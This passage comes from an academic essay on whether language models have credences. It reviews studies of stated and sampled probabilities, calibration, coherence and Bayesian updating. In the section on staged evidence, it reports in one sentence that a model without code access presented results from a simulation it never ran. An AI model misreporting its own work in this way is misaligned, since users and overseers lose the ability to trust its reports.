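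| Probabilities for the same claim | If the weights hold the credence | If each conversation has its own | If each persona has its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives 0.9 in one conversation and 0.6 in another | Inconsistent | Two bearers disagree | Inconsistent |
| The assistant gives 0.9 and, in another conversation, a conspiracy theorist played by the model gives 0.1 | Inconsistent, unless the model is pretending | Two bearers disagree | Two bearers disagree |
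| The assistant gives 0.9 and later 0.6 in one conversation | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| The assistant gives 0.9, then plays a conspiracy theorist who gives 0.1, in one conversation | Inconsistent, unless the model is pretending | Inconsistent, unless the model is pretending | Two bearers disagree |

The second option only partly excuses inconsistency between conversations. Each of the four numbers for Fincher comes from a different prompt, so on this view they might belong to four different bearers. But a researcher can copy a conversation, ask for a probability in one copy and offer a bet in the other. Because both copies continue the same text, together they show what a single instance was disposed to do. Lewis's definition also depends partly on what a state normally does in things of the same kind. If no two instances of a model treated the same evidence alike, it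 would be hard to find any normal role for their states.

A model's weights stay the same when a user types in new evidence, so a credence that belonged to the weights could never respond to it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that someone who can't change an opinion doesn't really believe it. They reply that models do learn within a conversation, and they distinguish lasting representations in the weights from temporary ones in the activations a prompt produces.

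Conditionalisation might connect the credences of the weights with those of an instance. The weights could encode a conditional credence, such as 0.5 in an infection given a positive test. An instance that has read about a positive test would then have a credence of 0.5 in the infection. Different instances could have different credences in the infection, as long as the differences are explained by what they have read. Strictly speaking, each message creates a new instance because it makes the text longer, so whatever has the credences would also have to last through a conversation.

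Personas raise a further difficulty because one can play a role without believing what one says. An actor who plays a flat-earther doesn't believe that the Earth is flat. If the assistant is a role in the same sense, its stated probabilities might be no better evidence of credences than the actor's lines are. To tell belief from performance, we would have to find something in the network or elsewhere in its behaviour that still tracks the truth while the persona denies it.

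### Evidence that would persuade each side

Keeling and Street would want evidence of an ability that degrees of confidence explain better than any rival explanation does, and then a reason to think that a particular test measures those degrees. More reports of confidence from models would not be enough. Hofweber and colleagues hold that whether a model has beliefs depends largely on whether training gave its states the aim of truth, so they would look at how its developers trained it. If training did give the states that aim, assent probabilities would measure the model's credences, and coherence tests would show how rational those credences are. Failing the coherence tests, even badly, would not be evidence that the model lacks credences.

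Herrmann and Levinstein would look for a state inside the network that meets their four conditions to a high degree, and would give special weight to experiments in which altering that state changes what the model writes. An interpretationist would not need such experiments, but would need the model's actions to make sense as steps towards stable goals across many prompts. Schwitzgebel would attribute belief* to a system that gives steady answers and draws sensible inferences. He would also want to know whether the system is conscious before calling it a full believer, and he expects that question to stay open for a long time. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs require only behaviour that can be interpreted as belief.

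Success on material that no training text contains, such as an invented disease with invented test results, should impress a sceptic most. Grzankowski and colleagues call newly written tasks the best safeguard against memorised answers, but they warn that there is no clear standard for how new a task must be. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle probably doesn't make it new enough.

If the evidence about the invented disease changed both the probability a model states and the treatment it chooses, with each question asked in a separate copy of the same conversation, most of these authors would count the result in favour of credences. Herrmann and Levinstein would still ask whether one internal state produced both changes, because a model could calculate the probability separately for each answer.

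## Evidence from reported and sampled probabilities

Much of the research on models' credences measures probabilities without using bets or decisions. Researchers ask a model for a percentage, count how often it gives each answer over repeated samples, or read its token probabilities. They then check whether the numbers match the facts or are consistent with each other. Keeling and Street raise a separate objection to each of these three methods.

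### Stated probabilities

A stated probability is a random draw from the model's output distribution. Suppose someone asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the distribution gives "90%" a probability of 0.6 and "60%" a probability of 0.4. One user may read 90% and another 60%, although the model is in the same state both times. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence, because chance determines whether the model reports the right one.

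We can get around this objection by asking the model many times. Keeling and Street accept that if the most frequent report over 100 trials is 95 per cent, and nearly all the others lie between 93 and 97, a credence of about 0.95 is a plausible inference. People's reports probably vary in the same way. Reports split between 90 and 60 per cent are harder to interpret. The most frequent report might be 90 while the average is 78, a figure the model never gives. At a temperature near 0, the program almost always picks the most likely token, so users would almost always see 90, but this only hides the 60.

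Repetition doesn't remove a bias that affects every report. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested three models from 2024. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo reported 100 per cent confidence in every answer to 250 questions about logical fallacies, although roughly a third of their answers were wrong. On questions about causes, GPT-4-turbo reported at least 95 per cent confidence in 78 per cent of its answers, but never gave better than even odds that it was right. Taken literally, those odds imply confidence of at most 50 per cent, though the model may have used odds incorrectly.

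Pawitan and Holmes also asked the models to reconsider their answers, assuming that a confident model would keep them. Mistral Large 2 kept only 13 per cent of its answers about causes after the prompt "Please think again carefully". It kept 98 per cent when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask for a second look. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models had no internally coherent sense of confidence. A simpler explanation here is that the unexplained request implied the answer was wrong, and the model changed its answer in response.

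A further worry is that a model can learn the rules for talking about belief without applying them to itself. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The models mostly recognised the oddity, and accepted such sentences far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But the states of mind they attributed to a speaker did not match those in which they would have chosen the same words themselves. Several models also named G. E. Moore, who described the paradox in 1942, in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.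 Because the experiment was about an imaginary speaker, it shows only that a model could know how confident people talk without its own percentages reflecting any credence.

### Temperature, sampling and words

Answer frequency doesn't depend on a single draw, but it does depend on settings that the user chooses. The softmax formula divides every logit by the temperature T. If "True" and "False" are the only possible tokens, with logits x_True and x_False, the odds between them are

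p(True) / p(False) = exp((x_True − x_False)/T)

The odds at temperature T equal the odds at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/T. If "True" has probability 0.75 at temperature 1, its odds at that temperature are 3 to 1.

- At a temperature of 0.5, the odds are 3² = 9 to 1, so the probability is 0.90.
- At a temperature of 2, the odds are √3 ≈ 1.73 to 1, so the probability is about 0.63.

The prompt, parameters and logits are the same in each case, so if the model has a credence, it presumably didn't change when the user adjusted the setting.

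When answers are longer than one token, temperature can change which answer is most frequent. For example, a model might start its answer with "David" with a probability of 0.6 and "Quentin" with a probability of 0.4. After "David", it is equally likely to write "Fincher" or "Lynch", and after "Quentin" it always writes "Tarantino". At a temperature of 1, "Quentin Tarantino" is the most frequent answer, with a probability of 0.40, while "David Fincher" and "David Lynch" have 0.30 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "David" rises to 0.69, so Fincher and Lynch get 0.35 each and Tarantino gets 0.31.

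The sampling method has a similar effect. Under top-p sampling, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If "True" has a probability of 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7, "True" is the only token in that set, and the model will answer "True" every time.

To remove this distortion, Keeling and Street propose using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a top-p threshold of 1, which excludes nothing. Answers then follow the distribution the model learned, but Keeling and Street point out that we still lack a reason to think this distribution reveals credences. A model would need some mechanism that turned a credence of 0.75 into 75 answers out of 100, and they leave open whether there is one. This approach also suits chat assistants less well, because later training has reshaped the distribution they first learned from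 text.

Researchers can read token probabilities instead of sampling, but these are probabilities of words, and a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues count only clear forms of yes and no, which leaves out words like "probably". Keeling and Street illustrate the problem with including such words, using an example in which "Yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" has 12 per cent. The 12 per cent measures how likely the model is to say "probably", but the word itself also expresses a degree of confidence. Suppose the remaining 18 per cent goes to "No". Counting "probably" as a yes gives 0.82, while counting it as 70 per cent of a yes gives about 0.78. Nothing in the model's output determines which figure is right, or whether either is its credence.

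### What calibration shows

The way models learn may explain why they give an answer more consistently the more likely it is to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group a model's sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They define the model's semantic confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often that answer is correct. For example, when its semantic confidence is 70 per cent, its most common answer should be correct on 70 per cent of questions.

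Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the penalty that models minimise in their initial training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions, but that answer is correct on only 60 per cent of them. If we treat the other answers as a single alternative, the average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to about 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty, and conjecture that training finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. To make one, the model has to change the probability of its first word according to how likely it is to end up giving its top answer, so it needs information about its own range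 of answers before it starts writing.

The theory predicts good calibration in base models, which have had only this initial training, as long as they answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They put five worked examples in each prompt and drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

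Later training often made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on which of two responses is preferable. Step-by-step reasoning also made calibration worse. Base models that reasoned before answering school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it appeared in well under 100 per cent of the samples.

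The researchers also trained small add-on networks to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated. This supports the idea that a calibrated model has some information about its likely answers before it begins to write.

That is part of the mechanism Keeling and Street were looking for, but it links the model's answers to the facts without requiring credences. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record publishes thousands of forecasts, and a model learns to write "70 per cent chance of rain" wherever she would have. Its forecasts would be as well calibrated as hers, but they would be predictions of what she would write. Imitation is a less convincing explanation of good calibration on days unlike any she has written about. To predict her forecasts for those days, the model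 would have to respond to the same signs of rain that she does, and a state that responds to those signs plays part of the role of a credence. Calibration on unfamiliar material is therefore better evidence than calibration on well-known questions, though it doesn't show that the model uses the number for anything.

If calibration were enough for credence, there would be an excellent case that a model with half a billion parameters that can only continue documents has credences, and training it to be an assistant would often weaken that case. Hofweber and colleagues think such training strengthens the case, because in their view a model's states need later training to acquire the aim of truth.

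Poor calibration doesn't show that a model lacks credences. Suppose a student is 70 per cent confident of her best answer to each of 100 exam questions, and 70 of those answers are right. Her credences are perfectly calibrated. But if she gets a mark for each correct answer, she should give her best answer however often the examiner repeats the question. By the measure Nakkiran and colleagues use, she is then 100 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time. Training that rewards good responses gives a model a similar incentive, so it may make the model's frequencies look overconfident by changing how it answers, without changing how confident it is. Step-by-step reasoning can instead make the frequencies look underconfident. If 20 of 50 attempts at a sum contain various slips, the correct answer has a frequency of 0.6. This frequency measures how reliably the model calculates, and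 the model might still be sure of each result when it reaches it.

### Consistent answers that give way

A model that gives the same answer every time has the highest possible answer frequency, but it may still abandon that answer easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One question was who served as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). The researchers then added misleading context, such as a conversation in which other agents agreed that the answer was Jacob Palis. Accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

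In their main experiments, on four models and 2,000 facts, they looked for a way to predict which answers would hold. For each fact, they prepared about eight questions on related facts and scored the model by

score = f × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

where f is the frequency of the correct answer to the main question, and f₁ to fₘ are the frequencies for the m related ones. A model that always gets the main question right and gets four related ones right with frequencies of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36^(1/4), or about 0.77.

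Xu and colleagues then took only the facts on which a model's answers were perfectly consistent, and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points in the high-scoring group and 28.8 in the low-scoring group. The falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points for a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering.

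The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7, which makes perfect consistency more likely than at a temperature of 1. If an answer has a single rival and a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, all 30 draws would produce it about 4 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but about 28 per cent of the time at 0.7. Some of the "perfectly consistent" answers may therefore have had rivals with noticeable probability from the start.

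Xu and colleagues call beliefs "brittle" when models abandon them, but changing one's answer can be reasonable when other people disagree. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in an answer, and each person's dissent is four times as probable if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Three independent dissenters reduce her odds from 99:1 to 99:64, a credence of about 0.61. A fourth lowers it to 0.28. Changing one's answer is harder to justify in some of the researchers' tests, where the other agents make only true statements about the wrong candidate, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer is Newton. Those statements are not evidence about the question, so they give the model no reason to change its answer.

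Answers that the model gave in every sample thus differed widely in how much pressure they could withstand. Either the model's credences in these answers differed in a way that answer frequency did not reflect, or the model responded differently to similar evidence on different questions.

### Testing the probability axioms

Tests of calibration need the correct answers, whereas tests of coherence need only questions that are logically related. The simplest compares a claim with its complement, since the probabilities of "it will rain" and "it will not rain" should add up to 1. For conjunctions, "it will rain and be windy" can't be more probable than "it will rain". There is also an exact rule:

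P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

The probabilities of two events should add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does. If a model gives 0.6 to rain, 0.5 to wind, 0.3 to both and 0.7 to at least one, the first sum is 1.1 and the second is 1.0, so the model's probabilities are incoherent by 0.1. A model should also give the same probability for paraphrases such as "Will it rain?" and "Is it true that it will rain?"

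Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran such tests on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with published weights, which they ran without step-by-step reasoning. They used 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For 100 of them, the model had to judge whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For each label X, the researchers asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is either of the other two. They also asked a multiple-choice question about which label applies. For Qwen, they recorded the probability of "yes" as the first token. For the first two kinds of question, they also recorded a probability that the model wrote out.

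| Test | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of "X" plus "not X" from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "no" to both "X" and "not X", out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average total for the three labels (should be 1) | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Average gap between "not X" and "one of the other two" | 0.060 | 0.106 | not asked |
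| Average gap between yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities | 0.091 | 0.131 | not asked |

Qwen's first-token results are the least coherent. When the researchers asked about entailment, its probability of "yes" averaged 0.11 for the plain question and 0.42 for the negated one. These should sum to 1 but sum to only 0.53. Its stated probabilities err in the opposite direction, with more cases of "yes" to both questions. If Qwen has one credence in each claim, at least one of these measurements distorts it. Li and colleagues infer that the incoherence is partly due to the method of measurement.

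The stated probabilities look more coherent partly because they are coarse. Of Qwen's 960 answers, 70 per cent were either 0.95 or 0.05. These two figures add to 1, so a model that uses only them passes the test whenever it gives 0.95 for one question and 0.05 for the other. Passing then shows that the model distinguishes true from false, which it could do with all-or-nothing beliefs.

Sensitivity to wording may account for some of the other failures. Jev's probabilities for two descriptions of the same complement, "not X" and "one of the other two", differed by 0.060, about as much as its probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from a sum of 1. Li and colleagues had no separate paraphrases to compare. Random variation explains much less, since repeating the same request to Jev would produce an apparent violation of only about 0.013.

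Results for one mid-sized model don't apply to all language models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for complements added up to almost exactly 1. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate the axioms less often than smaller ones.

It also matters whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often failed to add up to 1, differed between equivalent descriptions, or were lower for a claim than for another claim that implies it. Within a single conversation, stronger models were mostly coherent. This may be because a model has separate credences in each conversation, in which case only probabilities from the same conversation need to be coherent. But the model may instead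 be using its earlier answers. If it has already written "70 per cent" for rain, it can calculate the probability of no rain by subtraction. Asking each question in a separate copy of the same conversation, so that the model can't see its other answers, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Another test of coherence is whether a model updates its probabilities on new evidence as Bayes' theorem, the arithmetic behind conditionalisation, requires. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' probabilities depart from the theorem when models take evidence into account in different ways. Some methods produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better task performance than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities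 misrepresent the world, so correct reasoning from them gives poor results.

The doctor's test for an infection, which should raise a credence from 0.2 to 0.5, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model wrongly believes that 40 per cent of uninfected patients test positive, when the true figure is 20 per cent. If it calculated exactly from that belief, it would arrive at 0.33. If it answers 0.45 instead, it is incoherent but closer to the correct value of 0.5. It may have drawn on knowledge of infections that it did not use when estimating the error rate, which would mean that it has no single consistent picture of the case.

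### Incoherent people and coherent calculators

Those who think language models have credences can reply that people are incoherent too. Li and colleagues describe support theory, a psychological theory developed mainly by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. It predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities add up to more than 1. Jev fits this pattern, while Qwen's first-token probabilities show the reverse. The theory also predicts that describing "not X" as a list of alternatives makes it seem more likely, but neither system fits this prediction. Li and colleagues also cite Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, who found in 2024 that language models' probability judgments were incoherent in ways similar to people's.

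The reply succeeds against anyone who argues that incoherent probabilities can't come from credences. A simple model shows how they might. Suppose a judge has a coherent probability p for a claim, and estimates it by recalling many cases and counting those in which the claim holds, but misreads each case with probability d. On average, she will report

(1 − 2d)p + d

Her reports for a claim and its negation still add up to 1, because the errors cancel. For three exclusive possibilities they add up to 1 + d. With d at 0.14, the total is 1.14 and her average for "one of the other two" is 0.62, and both match Jev's. Her average for "not X" would also be 0.62, but Jev's was 0.67, so noise of this kind could explain only part of Jev's behaviour.

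The reply gives much less support to the claim that models have credences. We have other reasons to think that people have them, such as the risks they take, so we can treat their incoherent answers as mistakes. Yamin and colleagues similarly allow that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. Without such reasons, the size of the failure matters more. If a person rejected both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 cases, we would suspect that she had misunderstood the questions. A resemblance to human errors is also ambiguous, because a model that learned from human judgments could imitate their biases.

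A system can be coherent without having beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their tests by answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its complement, though its answers would contain no information about the texts. A spreadsheet of thirty years of weather records has no beliefs either, but it is informative as well as coherent. It can give the exact frequency of rain, of wind, or of any combination of them, and these frequencies always obey the probability axioms. Some answer formats also guarantee coherence. Jev's multiple-choice probabilities add up to 1 on every question, but its separate yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 texts.

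Researchers can study these numbers without deciding whether they express credences. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, defines a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities that researchers elicit from it, without assuming that these correspond to internal states. Under that definition, the spreadsheet has beliefs about the weather once someone gets a probability from it, whereas Lewis's definition also requires it to use that probability in deciding what to do.

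## Experiments that vary the evidence or the known chance

A model's probabilities can be consistent with one another without responding to evidence. To test whether they respond, researchers give the model new information and compare its probabilities before and after. The correct size of the change is harder to determine because it depends on what else the model takes to be true. Some researchers get the figures needed to calculate it from the model itself. Others invent a simple scenario and put every relevant figure in the prompt.

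### Updates judged by the model's own likelihoods

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* takes its figures from the model and introduces a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One test item is about a speaker's favourite author, with William Shakespeare and Jane Austen among the options. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers make three measurements, each with a separate instance of the model:

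- the prior, which is the probability of each name after "My favourite author is", without the evidence
- the likelihood, which is the probability of the words "social observers" when the text has already named Shakespeare, or Austen, as the favourite
- the posterior, which is the probability of each name when the evidence comes first

For options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they compare two changes in log-odds:

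expected change = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed change = ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Suppose a model at first gives Austen half the probability it gives Shakespeare, and "social observers" is four times as probable after Austen's name as after his. The odds on Austen should rise from 1:2 to 2:1, a change in log odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. If they rise only to 1:1, the observed change is ln 2, or about 0.69.

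The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed changes over 6,460 comparisons. A model whose log-odds always moved half as far as they should would still score a perfect 1, so the study also reports the gradient of the line relating the two changes. The gradient would be 0.5 for such a model and 1 for one that followed Bayes' theorem exactly. The study covers only base models. The table compares a smaller and a larger one from each of five families, with the smaller model's figure first.

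| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14, 1.61 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.33 | 64%, 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21, 12.00 | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.40 | 64%, 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67, 10.31 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.35 | 70%, 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24, 8.03 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.46 | 74%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09, 14.77 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.48 | 74%, 76% |

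Larger models did better, but every model updated too little. With a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by about 2. A doctor who updated like this would go from a credence of 0.2 in an infection to about 0.33 after the positive test, but she should reach 0.5. The researchers don't know the reason, though they found the gradient was lower for less probable evidence. Measurement error may also contribute. The probability of "social observers" depends on how people phrase things as well as what they mean, and random error in the expected changes flattens the line even if the updates are the right size.

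A high coefficient would not be surprising in a good predictor of text. If people who like Austen write about social observers more often, a model that has learned this pattern will show it whichever sentence comes first. According to the study, token probabilities may not match whatever beliefs guide a model's actions.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

*From Prompts to Posteriors* follows models through a series of updates in two environments. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking any yes-or-no questions it likes, such as "Does it swim?" The researchers use the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal to calculate how its probabilities should change, so the game tests whether the model is consistent with itself. In ProteinWorld, the model tries to place an imaginary protein in one of eight invented classes. The prompt gives a prior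 probability for each class and describes exactly how six experiments behave, so each class has one correct probability after every result.

The researchers first confirmed that the stronger models were coherent enough within one conversation to compare with a Bayesian program. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities broke the axioms in 10 per cent of cases, and Gemma 4 31B's did so in one case out of 30. Across separate conversations, the rate was above half for almost every combination of model and axiom.

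Five models that answered without step-by-step reasoning soon departed from the correct probabilities in both environments. The probability they gave to the true answer ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments. With reasoning, models were almost exactly right in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in 20 Questions. A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer, so it requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without a way to run code it reported results from a simulation it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

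Because the ProteinWorld prompt supplies every figure, success may show only that the model can do the calculation. 20 Questions is better evidence of updating, since its prompt doesn't give the probability that a penguin counts as a swimmer. But the model may still be checking each animal against the whole list of answers at every turn, without keeping any opinion from one turn to the next. Lewis's definition allows for this, as long as the probability the model reaches each time then guides what it does.

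Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave models less opportunity to calculate. They showed seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters 100 flips of a coin, one per turn, and after each flip read the token probability of heads for the next. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability after h heads in t flips is

(h + 1) / (t + 2)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, this is 76/102, or about 0.75. All the models tended to move in the right direction, but the smaller ones stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. However, the prompt asked the model to "predict the next flip", and the best guess for a coin that mostly lands heads is heads, so the larger models may have just been better at giving the best guess.

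Their other tasks showed clearer problems. Larger models became better at working out what type of film viewer a set of ratings came from, but this did not reliably help them predict the viewer's next rating. Models' answers also depended on how the evidence was presented. Smaller models gave visibly different probabilities when the same coin flips came in a single prompt. When judging who was at fault in a social conflict, models that talked with one of the people involved favoured that person more than models that only read the same account.

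Training can improve how well a model updates on evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers, over five rounds. The user's choices are evidence of how much she cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. They trained one version of Gemma 2 9B on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which are sometimes wrong because the program has limited evidence of her preferences, and another on her actual choices. The first version agreed with the program's best recommendation 84 per cent of the time and the second did so 69 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

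The order of the earlier rounds did not affect either version's accuracy, which is what conditionalisation requires. When the version trained on the program's recommendations got one wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the program's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. For the other version, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent. Memorising the program's top choices would not explain why the models ranked the remaining flights so well. But researchers deliberately trained this one narrow skill, so the result shows what a model can learn rather than how models usually respond to evidence.

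### True, irrelevant and conflicting evidence

Most evidence outside such games comes without numbers. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from science, trivia and arithmetic datasets and recorded the confidence they stated in their answers. Some prompts included a true explanation. Others included an explanation taken from a different question, one altered to support a wrong answer, or the true one with some altered sentences added. These are the averages for the science questions.

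| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: share correct | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| True | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Irrelevant | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Conflicting | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| True with conflicting sentences | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

True evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have had no effect, but it lowered confidence in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently follow Bayesian principles.

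However, the proposition can change during the experiment, because the model gives its confidence in whatever answer it chooses, and the evidence can change that answer. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a question about how animal cells get energy comes with a passage about flat tyres, and the model answers "tire" with a confidence of 0.1. It could report that figure whether its credence in the right answer, mitochondria, was still 0.9 or had collapsed. The share of correct answers is more informative. GPT-3.5's fell by 14 percentage points, so irrelevant passages must have changed many of its answers. GPT-4o's fell by only 3 points on a sample of 200 questions, which may be chance. A better experiment would ask for the probability of the same answer throughout.

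### The martingale test

Another test of updating needs no outside standard for how strong the evidence is. Suppose someone who began with every bias equally likely has seen a coin land heads three times in four flips. Her credence in heads on the next flip is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. If it lands heads, her credence for the following flip will be 5/7, and if it lands tails, 4/7. The average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, equals her present credence:

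2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

This holds for anyone who updates by conditionalisation. She can expect her credence to change, but not to rise or fall on average, because a reason to expect higher confidence later would already be a reason for higher confidence now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate the property with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have been treated. A company uses a language model to generate the other 50 results. The model's prediction for the next patient should not change, on average, if it first generates results for some of the others, because the generated results add no information about the drug.

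Falck and colleagues gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families 50 random binary values, like coin flips, and had the models continue the sequence many times. They then checked whether the average value drifted as the sequences went on, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian program. Over 25 further values, most models stayed within the range expected of the program, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coin biases. Over 100 values, models often fell outside the range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed with short texts about patients' symptoms. The researchers conclude that the way these models learn from a prompt is not Bayesian.

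They acknowledge that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, it will make at least one error in about 22 per cent of sequences of 25 values and 63 per cent of sequences of 100. Another problem with using the results as evidence about credences is that the test assumes the values a model writes are random draws from what it expects to happen. People asked to invent coin flips often switch between heads and tails too much, and we would not infer that they expect real coins to do the same.

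In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, and before each answer they recorded the exact probability the model gave each option. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the initial prompt removed most of the drift. The researchers also developed a fine-tuning method to reduce it.

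They point out that settling down is necessary for a martingale but does not prove that the model's probabilities form one. Even a true martingale would be weak evidence of reasonable updating here. A model could give option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4, then always repeat its first answer. Its probability for A would go to 1 in 60 per cent of sequences and to 0 in the rest, so the average would stay at 0.6 and the model would pass the test. But its first answer was no evidence about the question, so it should not have made the model certain. The test measures the probability that the model will give an answer next, which can differ from any credence it has that the answer is true.

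### Stating a chance, simulating a flip and being confident

The same distinction matters in experiments with coins and dice. Suppose someone knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Researchers can ask her for at least four things, and the right response depends on which one they ask for.

| Task | Possible prompt | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| State the chance | "How likely is heads?" | 70 per cent |
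| Guess the outcome | "Predict the next flip." | Heads, every time |
| Simulate a flip | "Anna flipped the coin and it landed on…" | Either; heads in 70 per cent of cases if the aim is to imitate the coin |
| Be confident in an outcome | "The coin has landed under this cup. Will you bet on heads?" | Yes, if the possible win is above 0.43 times the possible loss |

Only the last task depends directly on a credence about a particular flip. A novelist can have a fair coin land heads in every chapter without believing that fair coins always land heads.

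Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had models simulate coin flips. Their prompts began with statements such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time" and ended with an unfinished sentence about a flip for the model to complete. Base models usually gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated figure. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the figure was 0 or 100 per cent. In one family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did no better.

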